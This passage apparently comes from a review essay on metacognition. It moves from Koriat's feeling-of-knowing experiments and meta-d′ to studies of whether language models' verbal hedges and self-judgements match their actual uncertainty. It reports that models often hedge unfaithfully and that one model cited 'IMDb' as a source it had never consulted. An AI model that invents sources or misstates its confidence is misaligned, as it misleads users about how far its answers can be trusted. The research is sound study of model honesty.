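Wrong letters contributed to this. Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. The estimate was higher when the student had reported more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognition was lower in 15 of 19.

This account can explain why these judgements are accurate without assuming a mechanism that monitors memory. Of the letters that students reported, 89% were correct, so anyone who treats every letter they recall as a sign that they know the answer will be right most of the time. Koriat concludes that the accuracy of these judgements reflects people's memory more than their ability to monitor it.

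The same reasoning predicts that the feeling of knowing should mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat had found this in a 1976 study, in which people matched pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages. Confidence was positively correlated with accuracy on items that most people got right, but negatively correlated on items that most people got wrong. "What is the capital of Australia?" is a natural example of a question that most people get wrong, because "Sydney" comes to mind so easily.

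One detail in the letter data looks like direct access. When students reported four letters, their estimates averaged 89 if all four were correct and 82 if any were wrong, so they seemed to have some sense of which letters were correct. Koriat attributes this to correct letters coming to mind faster. In a second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, correct reports started sooner, and students gave higher estimates after fast reports than after slow ones with the same number of letters. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational, as Koriat admits about most of these results.

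Koriat then borrowed the comparison with observers that Nisbett and his colleagues had used for explanations of choices. In the first experiment, an observer who predicted recognition only from the number of letters a student had reported would have achieved a gamma of 0.58, while the students' own estimates achieved 0.55. In the second experiment, the figures were 0.56 for the count and 0.47 for the estimates. So the students' estimates showed no sign of drawing on anything useful beyond the letters they had reported. But even if people can't inspect what their memory holds, they do have private access to what it produces. This gave the students one advantage over an ordinary observer, who couldn't know about the letters until the students reported them.

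People can't judge whether they know a piece of general knowledge only by counting what comes to mind. Nelson and colleagues imagine someone who can't name Abraham Lincoln's assassin but remembers the theatre, the date and the leap to the stage. These memories would support a strong feeling of knowing the man's name, but not his shoe size, so the person must also be considering whether the memories are relevant to the question. Koriat accepts this and treats it as a slower, more deliberate inference that people make later in the search. He also suggests that familiarity with the question may matter most at the beginning, in which case the two cue-based accounts describe different stages of one process.

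### Separating confidence from performance

Gamma and AUROC have a weakness when used to compare people who differ in ability or tasks that differ in difficulty. Signal detection theory, which models decisions made from noisy evidence, explains why. Suppose someone uses familiarity to judge whether each word in a series appeared on an earlier list. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the gap between the average familiarity of old and new words, in standard deviations. If half of the words are old, an unbiased person with a d′ of 1 will be right 69% of the time, and one with a d′ of 2, 84%.

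Now suppose both people base their confidence on all the evidence they used to answer, and nothing else. Their confidence ratings will separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.66 for the first person and 0.80 for the second. The second person scores higher only because they find the task easier, not because they have better insight.

In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction called meta-d′, which Stephen Fleming and Lau discussed in a 2014 guide to measuring metacognition. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce a person's observed confidence ratings if their confidence used all the evidence behind their answers. If the person with a d′ of 2 gives ratings with an AUROC of only 0.66, their meta-d′ is 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives what Liu and colleagues call metacognitive efficiency, also known as the M-ratio. Here the ratio is 0.5, which means the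 confidence ratings reflect much less information than the answers do.

Meta-d′ is a better measure of how well confidence tracks performance, but it doesn't identify what the confidence is based on. In the word example, a person could have an M-ratio of 1 by reporting how familiar each word seemed, while believing that they remembered seeing it on the list.

### Judging one's own answers from outside

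The calculation of meta-d′ uses a first-order model of confidence as its ideal. In this model, the same evidence determines both a person's answer and how sure they feel about it. People can therefore be unsure of an answer, but they can't think it is probably wrong when they give it, because they would have chosen the other one. Yet people often press the wrong key and know it immediately. One way to account for this is to assume that more evidence arrives after the choice.

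Fleming and Nathaniel Daw argued in 2017 for a more general, second-order account. On this account, the part of the system that judges confidence has its own evidence, which overlaps with the evidence behind the choice but is not identical to it. It combines this evidence with what the person did to infer how likely the choice was to be right. Fleming and Daw point out that judging someone else's performance involves the same computation. In self-judgement, however, the evidence is more closely tied to the decision than an observer's evidence would usually be, so confidence could be an inference and still be more accurate than an outsider's guess.

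People don't necessarily experience this judgment as an inference. Koriat observes that people with a strong feeling of knowing often say they can sense the missing word itself. They are describing direct access, which the experiments give little support. In the first letter experiment, the students' estimates were well calibrated, so a feeling can be an accurate guide to the level of uncertainty even if people are mistaken about where it comes from.

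Some explanations of the feeling would be faithful. A student who said "I remember three of the letters" would be naming what raised the estimate. But someone who chose retrieval for a trick problem and explained that they had learned the answer earlier would be wrong about the cause. That person's choices could still be accurate across the experiment, because familiar problems were mostly ones whose answers people had learned. Since people can judge accurately whether they know something and still give either kind of explanation, a researcher has to vary the possible causes separately, as Reder and Ritter did, to find out whether a stated reason is faithful.

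## Whether a model's hedging matches how much its answers vary

Chatbots usually express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think", not in numbers. To check whether a hedge matches the model's own uncertainty, researchers have to measure both on the same scale. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a method that most later studies have adopted.

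### Scoring a hedge

The method splits a response into assertions and gives each one two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion, judging only from how the response words it. Yona and colleagues had another language model, Gemini Ultra, estimate this, and its scores broadly agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely". Confidence is the intrinsic measure from the goalkeeper example, taken here over 20 repeats of the question. Then

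faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the assertions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes "He was English, and he was probably born in 1931." All 20 repeats agree that he was English, so confidence and decisiveness are both 1 and the gap is 0. Twelve of the 20 contradict 1931, which makes confidence 0.4, while "probably" has a decisiveness of 0.7, so the gap is 0.3. The average gap is 0.15 and the response scores 0.85. Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.6 and the score 0.70. A gap of the same size caused by too much hedging would lower the score by the same amount.

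Averaging this score over many questions would overrate some models. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence. On easy questions, where its confidence averages 0.9, it would score 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the scores within each bin, then average the ten results. They call this conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. The model that never hedges now scores 0.5, because its faithfulness rises evenly from about 0.05 in the lowest bin to 0.95 in the highest.

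Papers that use cMFG generally read 0.5 as the score for hedging that is unrelated to confidence. This is correct for a model that is always fully decisive, or that switches at random between full decisiveness and none, but not for one that hedges moderately. A model that called every answer "about even" would have an average gap of 0.25 between decisiveness and confidence, and so would score 0.75, although its hedges would give the user no information. So 0.5 is a bad score, but 0.7 is clearly good only if decisiveness also rises with confidence.

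### How well models do

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real user queries and on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their answers varied a lot, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped a little. On PopQA, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 and GPT-4 reached 0.63, but every other score stayed below 0.6. Even in those two cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, because the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and asserted others they gave inconsistently.

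Those models are long out of date, but the gap remains. In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues put current leading models at about 0.5 to 0.7.

One could object that the judge interprets hedges as people do, but a model might use "perhaps" for answers it gives nearly every time, and the word would still be informative if the model used it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this kind of consistency. They averaged each model's confidence in the sentences where it used a given hedge on one dataset, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on the same dataset but by 0.26 on other datasets.

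Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from Liu and Cohan counting "no hedge at all" as a hedge. When they removed it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether such a model hedges gives some information about its confidence, much more than whether it chooses "likely" or "possibly".

### Better prompts

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) began by running the 2024 test on a larger scale, with 16 models and ten datasets. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Across datasets and prompts, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models.

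They also found that methods for making confidence match accuracy can make hedging less faithful. One such method, which has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them, cut GPT-4o-Mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

Their own remedy is a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to every question. The most effective version tells the model that it has high "metacognitive sensitivity" and gives examples of uncertainty language. It improved faithfulness by up to 61% and raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no uncertainty instruction. On PopQA, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with a plain request to hedge and 0.75 with the system prompt.

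When Liu and colleagues deleted the prompt's description of metacognitive sensitivity but kept the uncertainty language, GPT-4o-Mini still reached 0.69, about two-thirds of the gain. A model would score 0.75 by calling everything "about even". The prompt may therefore not be switching on self-monitoring. Some of the improvement could come from hedging more often, and an average score can't distinguish that from better tracking.

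### Training on the model's own inconsistency

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to hedge according to how consistent their answers were. For each of 5,654 PopQA questions, they drew ten answers from a model and measured how consistent each answer was with the others. They used a table to match each level of consistency to a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "certain" for anything above 0.90. Another language model worked the hedge into the answer, and they fine-tuned the original model on these hedged answers. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

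| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to hedge | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

These cMFG scores are for PopQA. The 13B model, trained only on PopQA questions, also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

There is good reason to think that the trained 13B model's hedges track its confidence to some degree. The model called more than half of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible", the table's wording for an answer that most repeats contradict, so it didn't simply settle on a medium hedge. If the same mix of hedges were spread evenly over all levels of confidence, and each hedge were taken at the middle of its range, the score would be about 0.63, well below the model's 0.78.

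It is less clear what the hedges track. The trained model writes its hedge in a single pass, without sampling other answers, so it must predict its own consistency from whatever information is available at that point. A rule such as "hedge when the name is rare" could explain some of the hedging, but not all of it, because the hedge also changes between answers to the same question. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the model answered in some samples that it was very likely Woody Allen, and in another that it was almost impossible that it was "Hartman Genus". An outsider who saw those two answers would probably rate their likelihood as the model did, so the result doesn't show privileged access.

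Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained a model with rewards instead of worked examples. The model rates its confidence in each sentence and receives a higher reward when the ratings match how consistent its answers are. It also predicts how well they match, and among its better attempts, the training gives more weight to those with accurate predictions. The method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. However, a separate language model converts the ratings into the hedges that users read, such as "it's likely that".

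### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and these often include remarks like "wait" or "I'm not sure". Users may well take them as signs of real doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with seven models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, law and stories that call for several steps of inference. They scored the decisiveness of each step and compared it with three estimates of confidence:

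- A hidden-state estimate combines the probabilities of the tokens in a step with those of earlier steps, using the model's activations to decide which earlier tokens are relevant.
- A token-probability estimate measures how sharply the model favours a few tokens over the alternatives as it writes.
- A resampling estimate returns to the start of a step, has the model continue ten times from there, and counts how many continuations agree with the original step.

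To test the effect of reasoning training, they compared two ordinary models with versions that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence by the hidden-state estimate rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The match between decisiveness and confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The Qwen model changed in the same direction. Both models wrote more hesitantly after the training but were no less confident by this estimate.

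Those figures come from a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows, so 0.5 has no special meaning on it. The variant also gives high scores to models that always sound sure and usually are. Before reasoning training, the Qwen model had a decisiveness of 0.97 and a confidence of 0.94 on competition mathematics, and it scored 0.91. A model can get that score without adjusting its wording to its confidence. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning training widened the gap between wording and confidence, but not that it removed an ability to match them. It also covers only models that learned by imitating another model's reasoning, and the 2026 position paper cites two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models did.

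The prompts from *MetaFaith* didn't help here. They changed the average match by roughly zero under all three estimates, although accuracy improved.

### Which uncertainty?

The three estimates often differ for the same text. In one case, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was asked whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled an earlier decision. After some wavering, it correctly answered no, with an average decisiveness of 0.57.

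| Estimate | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Faithfulness is the average of the gaps at individual steps, so the two overall averages aren't enough to calculate it. Depending on the row, the model described its doubt quite well or sounded much less sure than it was. Across all the tests, the correlation between a reasoning trace's decisiveness and its confidence was 0.63 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities and 0.10 when it was estimated by resampling.

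Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal that their words could express. That is possible, but the three methods could disagree even if such a signal exists, because they measure different things. Token probabilities depend on a step's wording as well as its content, which may be why they agree best with a score for wording. Resampling measures whether the model would take the same step again from the same point. In a story puzzle about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B reached the wrong answer in three steps, with a resampling confidence of 1.0. DeepSeek-R1-8B reached the right answer in 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.54, perhaps because long reasoning has many points where it could have gone differently.

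Resampling still seems a reasonable standard for short factual questions, because its meaning is plain and a user can check it by asking again. Long reasoning has no such natural standard, so the claim that a model hedged unfaithfully is incomplete unless it specifies which estimate of uncertainty the hedging is being compared with. Explanations of uncertainty also have to be judged against a particular estimate. "Records of minor players are sparse" might explain well why a model's answers vary between runs, but explain poorly why it gave a low probability to a particular token.

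### What the score leaves out

Suppose ten of the model's 20 repeated answers about the goalkeeper contradict 1931, and the model writes "The chances are about even that he was born in 1931, because records of minor players are sparse." Decisiveness and confidence are both 0.5, so the response scores a perfect 1.0. It would still score 1.0 if the real cause of the doubt were two players with the same name. The stated reason affects the score only if it makes the sentence sound more or less sure.

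In 2024, Yona and colleagues listed the ability to convey the source of uncertainty as an advantage of words over numbers, but they excluded ambiguous questions to focus on gaps in the model's knowledge. On the remaining questions, a model that always attributed its uncertainty to missing knowledge would usually have been right about the general kind of uncertainty. Their 2026 paper calls tracing uncertainty to its source "confidence attribution" and treats it as an open problem.

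The omission matters because models asked to hedge sometimes add other claims. Before its training, Eikema and colleagues' 13B model named a director for the film *Two of Us* "according to IMDb, but I cannot confirm this with absolute certainty". It was answering from memory and had not consulted IMDb. cMFG scores how sure that sentence sounds, and the invented source doesn't lower the score.

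## Whether models can tell what they know before they answer

A model hedges after it has chosen an answer, but a feeling of knowing can come before. In the goalkeeper example, a researcher would ask the model whether it knows the man's birth year before it has written "1931" or any other year. The model would then have no answer to reread, so an accurate judgement would have to come from how hard such questions usually are, or from some trace of the answer that the question activates. Psychologists faced the same two explanations for people's feelings of knowing, and they are just as hard to separate in models.

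### Predicting one's own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that later studies still use. The researchers, at Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), mostly before the models had any training as chatbots.

The first measure, P(True), is the probability a model gives to (A) when researchers show it its own answer to a question and ask whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was fairly well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

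Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. If a model's attempts to name the third US president are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, it can judge its uncertainty by reading the list, much as an outsider would. In any case, P(True) is a question about the world, since the model has no explicit way of telling whether it wrote the proposed answer.

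The second measure, P(IK), is the probability that the model knows the answer (IK stands for "I know"), and it needs no proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer many trivia questions 30 times each. If 20 of the answers to a question were right, its target was 20/30. They then added an extra output that turns the activations at a question's last token into a probability, and trained it with the rest of the model to predict these targets. P(IK) is therefore closer to a probe than to a model's written statements about itself. The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the extra output.

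The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model, first when trained only on trivia and then when trained on every task listed except the word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Completing a story with its last word | 0.61 | 0.85 |

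A model that had learned to judge whether it knew the answers to trivia questions could also do this for arithmetic, but did only somewhat better than guessing on the last two tasks. Calibration transferred worse than ranking did. On the story task, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly everything.

P(IK) also responded to text not included in its training. The model gave itself an 18% chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and 78% when the prompt began with an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. For maths problems, the score rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions partly misled the model but produced lower scores than correct ones, and the score fell when the solution belonged to a different problem. A score based only on the question's obscurity could not change in these ways.

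General difficulty could still explain this, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for others. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. They compared P(IK) on 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on its own set and 0.41 on B's, while B's was 0.48 on its own set and 0.41 on A's. Difficulty alone would not give each model a higher average on its own set, so P(IK) contains something specific to the model, but the differences are small, at five to seven points.

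A second test gave a weaker result. The researchers trained each model to predict its own record and the other's, and each record was predicted about as well by the other model as by the model it belonged to. For B's record, the AUROC was 0.87 when training started from B and 0.85 when it started from A. For A's record, it was 0.86 in both cases.

### Words that a model has but can't produce

A low P(IK) could mean that the model never learned the answer, or that it learned the answer but can't retrieve it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by giving language models a version of the tip-of-the-tongue experiment. They collected 2,406 definitions of target words, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and had Qwen2.5-72B reword them so that they wouldn't match dictionary entries. They then put that model and five others from the Qwen2.5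 and Llama 3.1 families, all with publicly downloadable weights, through three steps.

Each model first had 21 attempts to name the word, one that took the most probable token at every step and 20 that were random samples. A word counted as a failure only if none of the attempts gave an acceptable answer. This standard is strict but imperfect, since a word that a model produces on 10% of tries would still be missing from all 20 samples about 12% of the time. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

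The second step was a multiple-choice test with four options, repeated with the options in four different orders. Models picked the right word in at least three of the four orders for 89% of their English failures and 78% of their Chinese ones. These figures may overstate how often the models knew the word, because a model can also pass by choosing whichever option fits the definition best. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a plausible wrong one, models consistently chose the replacement in 28–41% of cases.

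In the third step, which uses no list of options, the researchers gave the model the first letter of the English word or the first character of the Chinese one and let it try again. The model would have produced some words on a second try anyway, so they also ran a "matched retry", which repeated the original request without a hint and drew 20 new samples.

| Share of failed words produced | English | Chinese |
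|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct cue added 50.3 points in English and 29.8 in Chinese, calculated from the unrounded figures. It helped all six models in both languages, while a wrong cue made them do worse than no cue.

Xia and colleagues gave the largest Qwen model a definition of the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times. But it picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from four options regardless of their order, and produced it in all 20 samples when told that the word began with "u". It never produced the word without a first letter or with a wrong one. When the researchers rejected "isolationism" and asked the model about its state, it replied that it did not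 know the word. Xia and colleagues call this case unusually clean.

Vague definitions seem unlikely to explain why the first-letter cue helped. Three people checked the 640 English failures by hand and confirmed that 330 had only one good answer, and the gain on those was 50.5 points, almost the same as overall. Constrained search, in which the model looks through the words it knows for one that begins with the given letter and fits the definition, is harder to rule out. When given the first letter of an invented word, models produced that word in only one of 3,196 cases, but a search through real words would also fail to find an invented one.

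The best evidence against constrained search comes from comparing the target with wrong words that fit the definition equally well. Models produced the target 62% of the time when given its first letter, and the equally good decoy 33% of the time when given the decoy's first letter. The comparison used only 44 English definitions, the interval for the difference was 8 to 48 points, and the target had no such advantage in Chinese. Either way, the model must have stored the word, but it is uncertain whether it had already linked the word to that definition.

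### What models say when a word won't come

A model that fails to produce a word could explain the failure by saying either that it doesn't know the word or that it knows the word but can't retrieve it. Xia and colleagues asked models to give the word, report a tip-of-the-tongue state, or say that they didn't know.

When researchers ask about a word matters a good deal, because in a new conversation the model's answer may be about a different word from the one they mean. One model could name "adventure" from its definition, but when asked separately for the first letter, it answered "E", apparently because the definition suggested "escapade". Xia and colleagues therefore preferred to ask just after rejecting the model's wrong answer.

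The result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report for words the model could recognise with the odds for words it could not. A ratio of 1 means the reports don't help distinguish the two kinds of word. The ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50. A modest ability remains possible, since a ratio of 1.50 would mean, for example, reports on 60% of recognisable words and 50% of unrecognisable ones. Asking in a new conversation gave a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.09.

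But recognition is a rough guide to whether a model knows a word. When given the first letter, models produced 63% of the English words they could recognise and 49% of those they could not. If half of the "unrecognisable" words were available to the models, even accurate tip-of-the-tongue reports would not separate the two groups well. A better test would compare the reports with the words that models produced when given the first letter.

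Across 14 models, how often a model reported the state depended mostly on its family. On the 1,503 English definitions, Gemma-3-27B reported it 4 times and Mistral-7B 1,468 times, although they had fairly similar numbers of recognisable failures (364 and 521). Mistral must have reported it for many words that it could name. The reports also depended on when the question was asked. Llama-3.1-70B reported the state 10 times in new conversations, but for 78% of its recognisable failures when asked after a rejected answer. Because the reports change this much with the model's training and the wording of the conversation, they probably reflect learned phrasing more than what is in the model's memory.

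Models also did badly when asked for a number. Before each model tried to name a word, Xia and colleagues asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was of picking the right word from four options. They also asked for a yes or no and recorded the probability of "Yes". The table shows how well these and other signals separated words the model failed to name from words it could name, with ranges across four models in two languages.

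| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spread of the 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| P(True) for the model's own answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe on activations | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.52–0.70 |
| Written rating, with a prompt urging the full range | 0.50–0.59 |
| Average failure rate of five other models | 0.86–0.93 |

The first two signals need the model to answer first, so the written rating should be compared with the probe and the probability of "Yes", which both did better. The "Yes" probability comes from nearly the same question as the rating, so some information about the coming failure reaches the model's output probabilities but is mostly lost when the model writes a number. Even with the stronger prompt, models used only 3 to 19 different ratings.

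A high rating for a word that the model later fails to name may still be correct, because the question was about recognising the word, and models recognised most of the words they couldn't name. However, the rating was no better at predicting recognition, with an AUROC of 0.48–0.56 for separating recognisable from unrecognisable failures. No other signal separated them reliably either, partly because there were so few unrecognisable words to test on (18 to 41 per model in English).

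The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against any claim of self-knowledge. How often five other models failed on a word predicted a model's failures better than any signal taken from the model itself. Nelson and colleagues found the same with people, whose feelings of knowing were less accurate than predictions from other people's recall. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend the probe as a practical warning signal, not as evidence of self-knowledge.

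They also didn't test people on the same task. The nearest human figure they cite comes from a study of general-knowledge questions, in which people recognised 34% of the answers they had failed to recall, when guessing would have given 25%. The models' 89% in English is far higher, but the materials differ too much for the gap to be good evidence of how human and machine memory compare. Nobody knows whether people's tip-of-the-tongue reports would be more accurate than the models' on these words, many of which are very rare.

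### What raises and lowers the judgement

If a model isn't reading its memory directly, its feeling of knowing must depend on something else. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran several tests modelled on the human experiments. They asked "Can you answer this question correctly?" and scored the reply as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For the first two tests, they used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to make this judgement.

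The first test used 1,149 trivia questions that the model had answered wrongly all 16 times. On some it gave a different wrong answer nearly every time, and on others it kept repeating the same one. Its average confidence score rose from 0.41 for the least consistent answers to 0.81 for the most consistent. But only 31 questions were in the most consistent group, and the correlation across all the questions was weak, at 0.24.

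The second test changed the text in front of the question. Fu and colleagues removed any text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average score | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

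Adding unrelated words cut the score by more than two-thirds without reducing the model's accuracy. False but relevant sentences raised the score more than true ones did, even though accuracy fell slightly. In both cases, the model's judgement of what it knew changed although its knowledge stayed about the same. If the model had explained its higher confidence by saying that it remembered the topic well, it would have been wrong, because the added sentence caused the increase.

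These results resemble Koriat's finding that wrong letters strengthen the feeling of knowing, and Reder and Ritter's findings on familiar questions. Fu and colleagues cite Koriat as their motivation but warn that their work doesn't validate his account of how people do it. The caution is justified because they had trained the model on whether its answers were correct. Consistent answers usually are correct, so this training could have taught the model to treat consistency as a sign of knowledge. They did not run the same tests on the model before this training, which could have shown whether it already did so.

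The text a model writes also changes its judgement of whether it can solve a problem. Fu and colleagues had the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B solve competition maths problems, then showed it longer and longer portions of its own solution and asked each time whether it could solve the problem. As the portion grew, the score moved towards the model's final answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

That result shows growing certainty, but not whether the score became more accurate. A separate test of the trained version on 440 problems compared the score with whether the solution was correct. From the question alone, the AUROC was 0.60, only slightly better than chance. It rose to 0.67 with half of the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it, so the extra certainty was largely justified. But a model that has its complete solution is checking an answer, as in P(True), and no longer predicting whether it can find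 one.

### Where the judgement forms

Fu and colleagues also looked for where in the network the yes-or-no judgement forms. They used causal tracing, a kind of patching that other researchers developed in 2022 to locate facts. They corrupted the name in the question so that the model lost track of the subject, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer brought back the original judgement. In Qwen2.5 models of all sizes, the effect peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers, whereas the 2022 work had found that facts depend most on layers about one-third of the way through. The peak stayed in nearly the same place when they changed the wording or answer labels of the judgement question in five different ways.

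Fu and colleagues suggest that the judgement acts on the model's knowledge and is separate from recalling a fact. The layer results are consistent with this, but a more mundane explanation might account for at least part of them. A model must choose "Yes" or "No" near the end of its processing, whatever the question, so restoring late activations might bring back the chosen word without revealing how the model chose it. The late effect appeared mainly at the tokens that follow the question, as this explanation would predict. Fu and colleagues accept that the location of the effect depends on the prompt and on the kind of intervention, and that it doesn't establish a separate mechanism for metacognition.

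### When knowledge changes and the judgement doesn't

If a model judged what it knows by checking its current memory, its judgements should stay accurate after it learns something. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on the answers to trivia questions, then used other trivia questions to test both their answers and their judgements of whether they knew the answers. The last column shows the results after a second round of training on the judgement itself.

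| Model | Correct answers, before and after | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20%, 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35%, 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39%, 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53%, 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66%, 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68%, 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
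| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74%, 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All seven models answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at telling which ones. The drop was severe only for the 3B model. Two others could barely do this to begin with, and the remaining three models' scores fell by 0.03 or 0.04.

The test questions were not used in training, so the table provides little evidence about facts the models had just learned. In another experiment, a 7B model went from 68% to 87% correct on questions it had been trained on, while the AUROC of its judgements on them fell from 0.70 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Fu and colleagues also changed 200 facts by editing the weights directly. The model's accuracy on these rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

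They describe this as the judgement falling out of step with the knowledge, but training may also have simply damaged the judgement. After ordinary training on facts, the 7B model called almost every question answerable, which suggests that it had stopped answering the yes-or-no question sensibly. A gentler method, which corrected only the wrong words in the model's own answers, reduced the AUROC on new questions to 0.60, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. If the judgement had only fallen behind, it should still have predicted what the model knew before training, but the AUROC figures do not show whether it did.

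Results from three successive updates are better evidence that a judge becomes outdated without retraining. Fu and colleagues trained one judge after the first update and didn't retrain it, and its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 by the third. Another judge, which they retrained after each update, stayed at 0.80.

### Training models to judge their own knowledge

Fu and colleagues' own training method was to save copies of the model at several points while it was learning new facts, then train one judge on all of them. The same question might be unanswerable for an early copy and answerable for a later one, so the judge couldn't do well just by memorising which questions are hard. This raised the AUROC on new questions after an update from 0.60 to 0.77, and a further stage, which also rewards the model for explaining why it can't answer, raised it to 0.81. An existing method also scored 0.81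 on the original model, so the new method's advantage is that it keeps working when the model is updated. Training the judgement did not help two older LLaMA-2 models, which stayed at chance level (0.50) even though they answered 64% and 70% of the questions correctly.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models on the match between two separate conversations. In one, the model answers a question. In the other, it replies yes or no to "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and never sees its answer. Counting how often the two agree can be misleading, because a model that knows 90% of the answers can score 90% by always saying yes. Park and colleagues therefore use a type 2 version of the d′ measure from signal detection theory:

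d′ (type 2) = z(share of "yes" on questions answered correctly) − z(share of "yes" on questions answered wrongly),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that says yes to 80% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong scores 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. One that always says yes with the same frequency scores 0.

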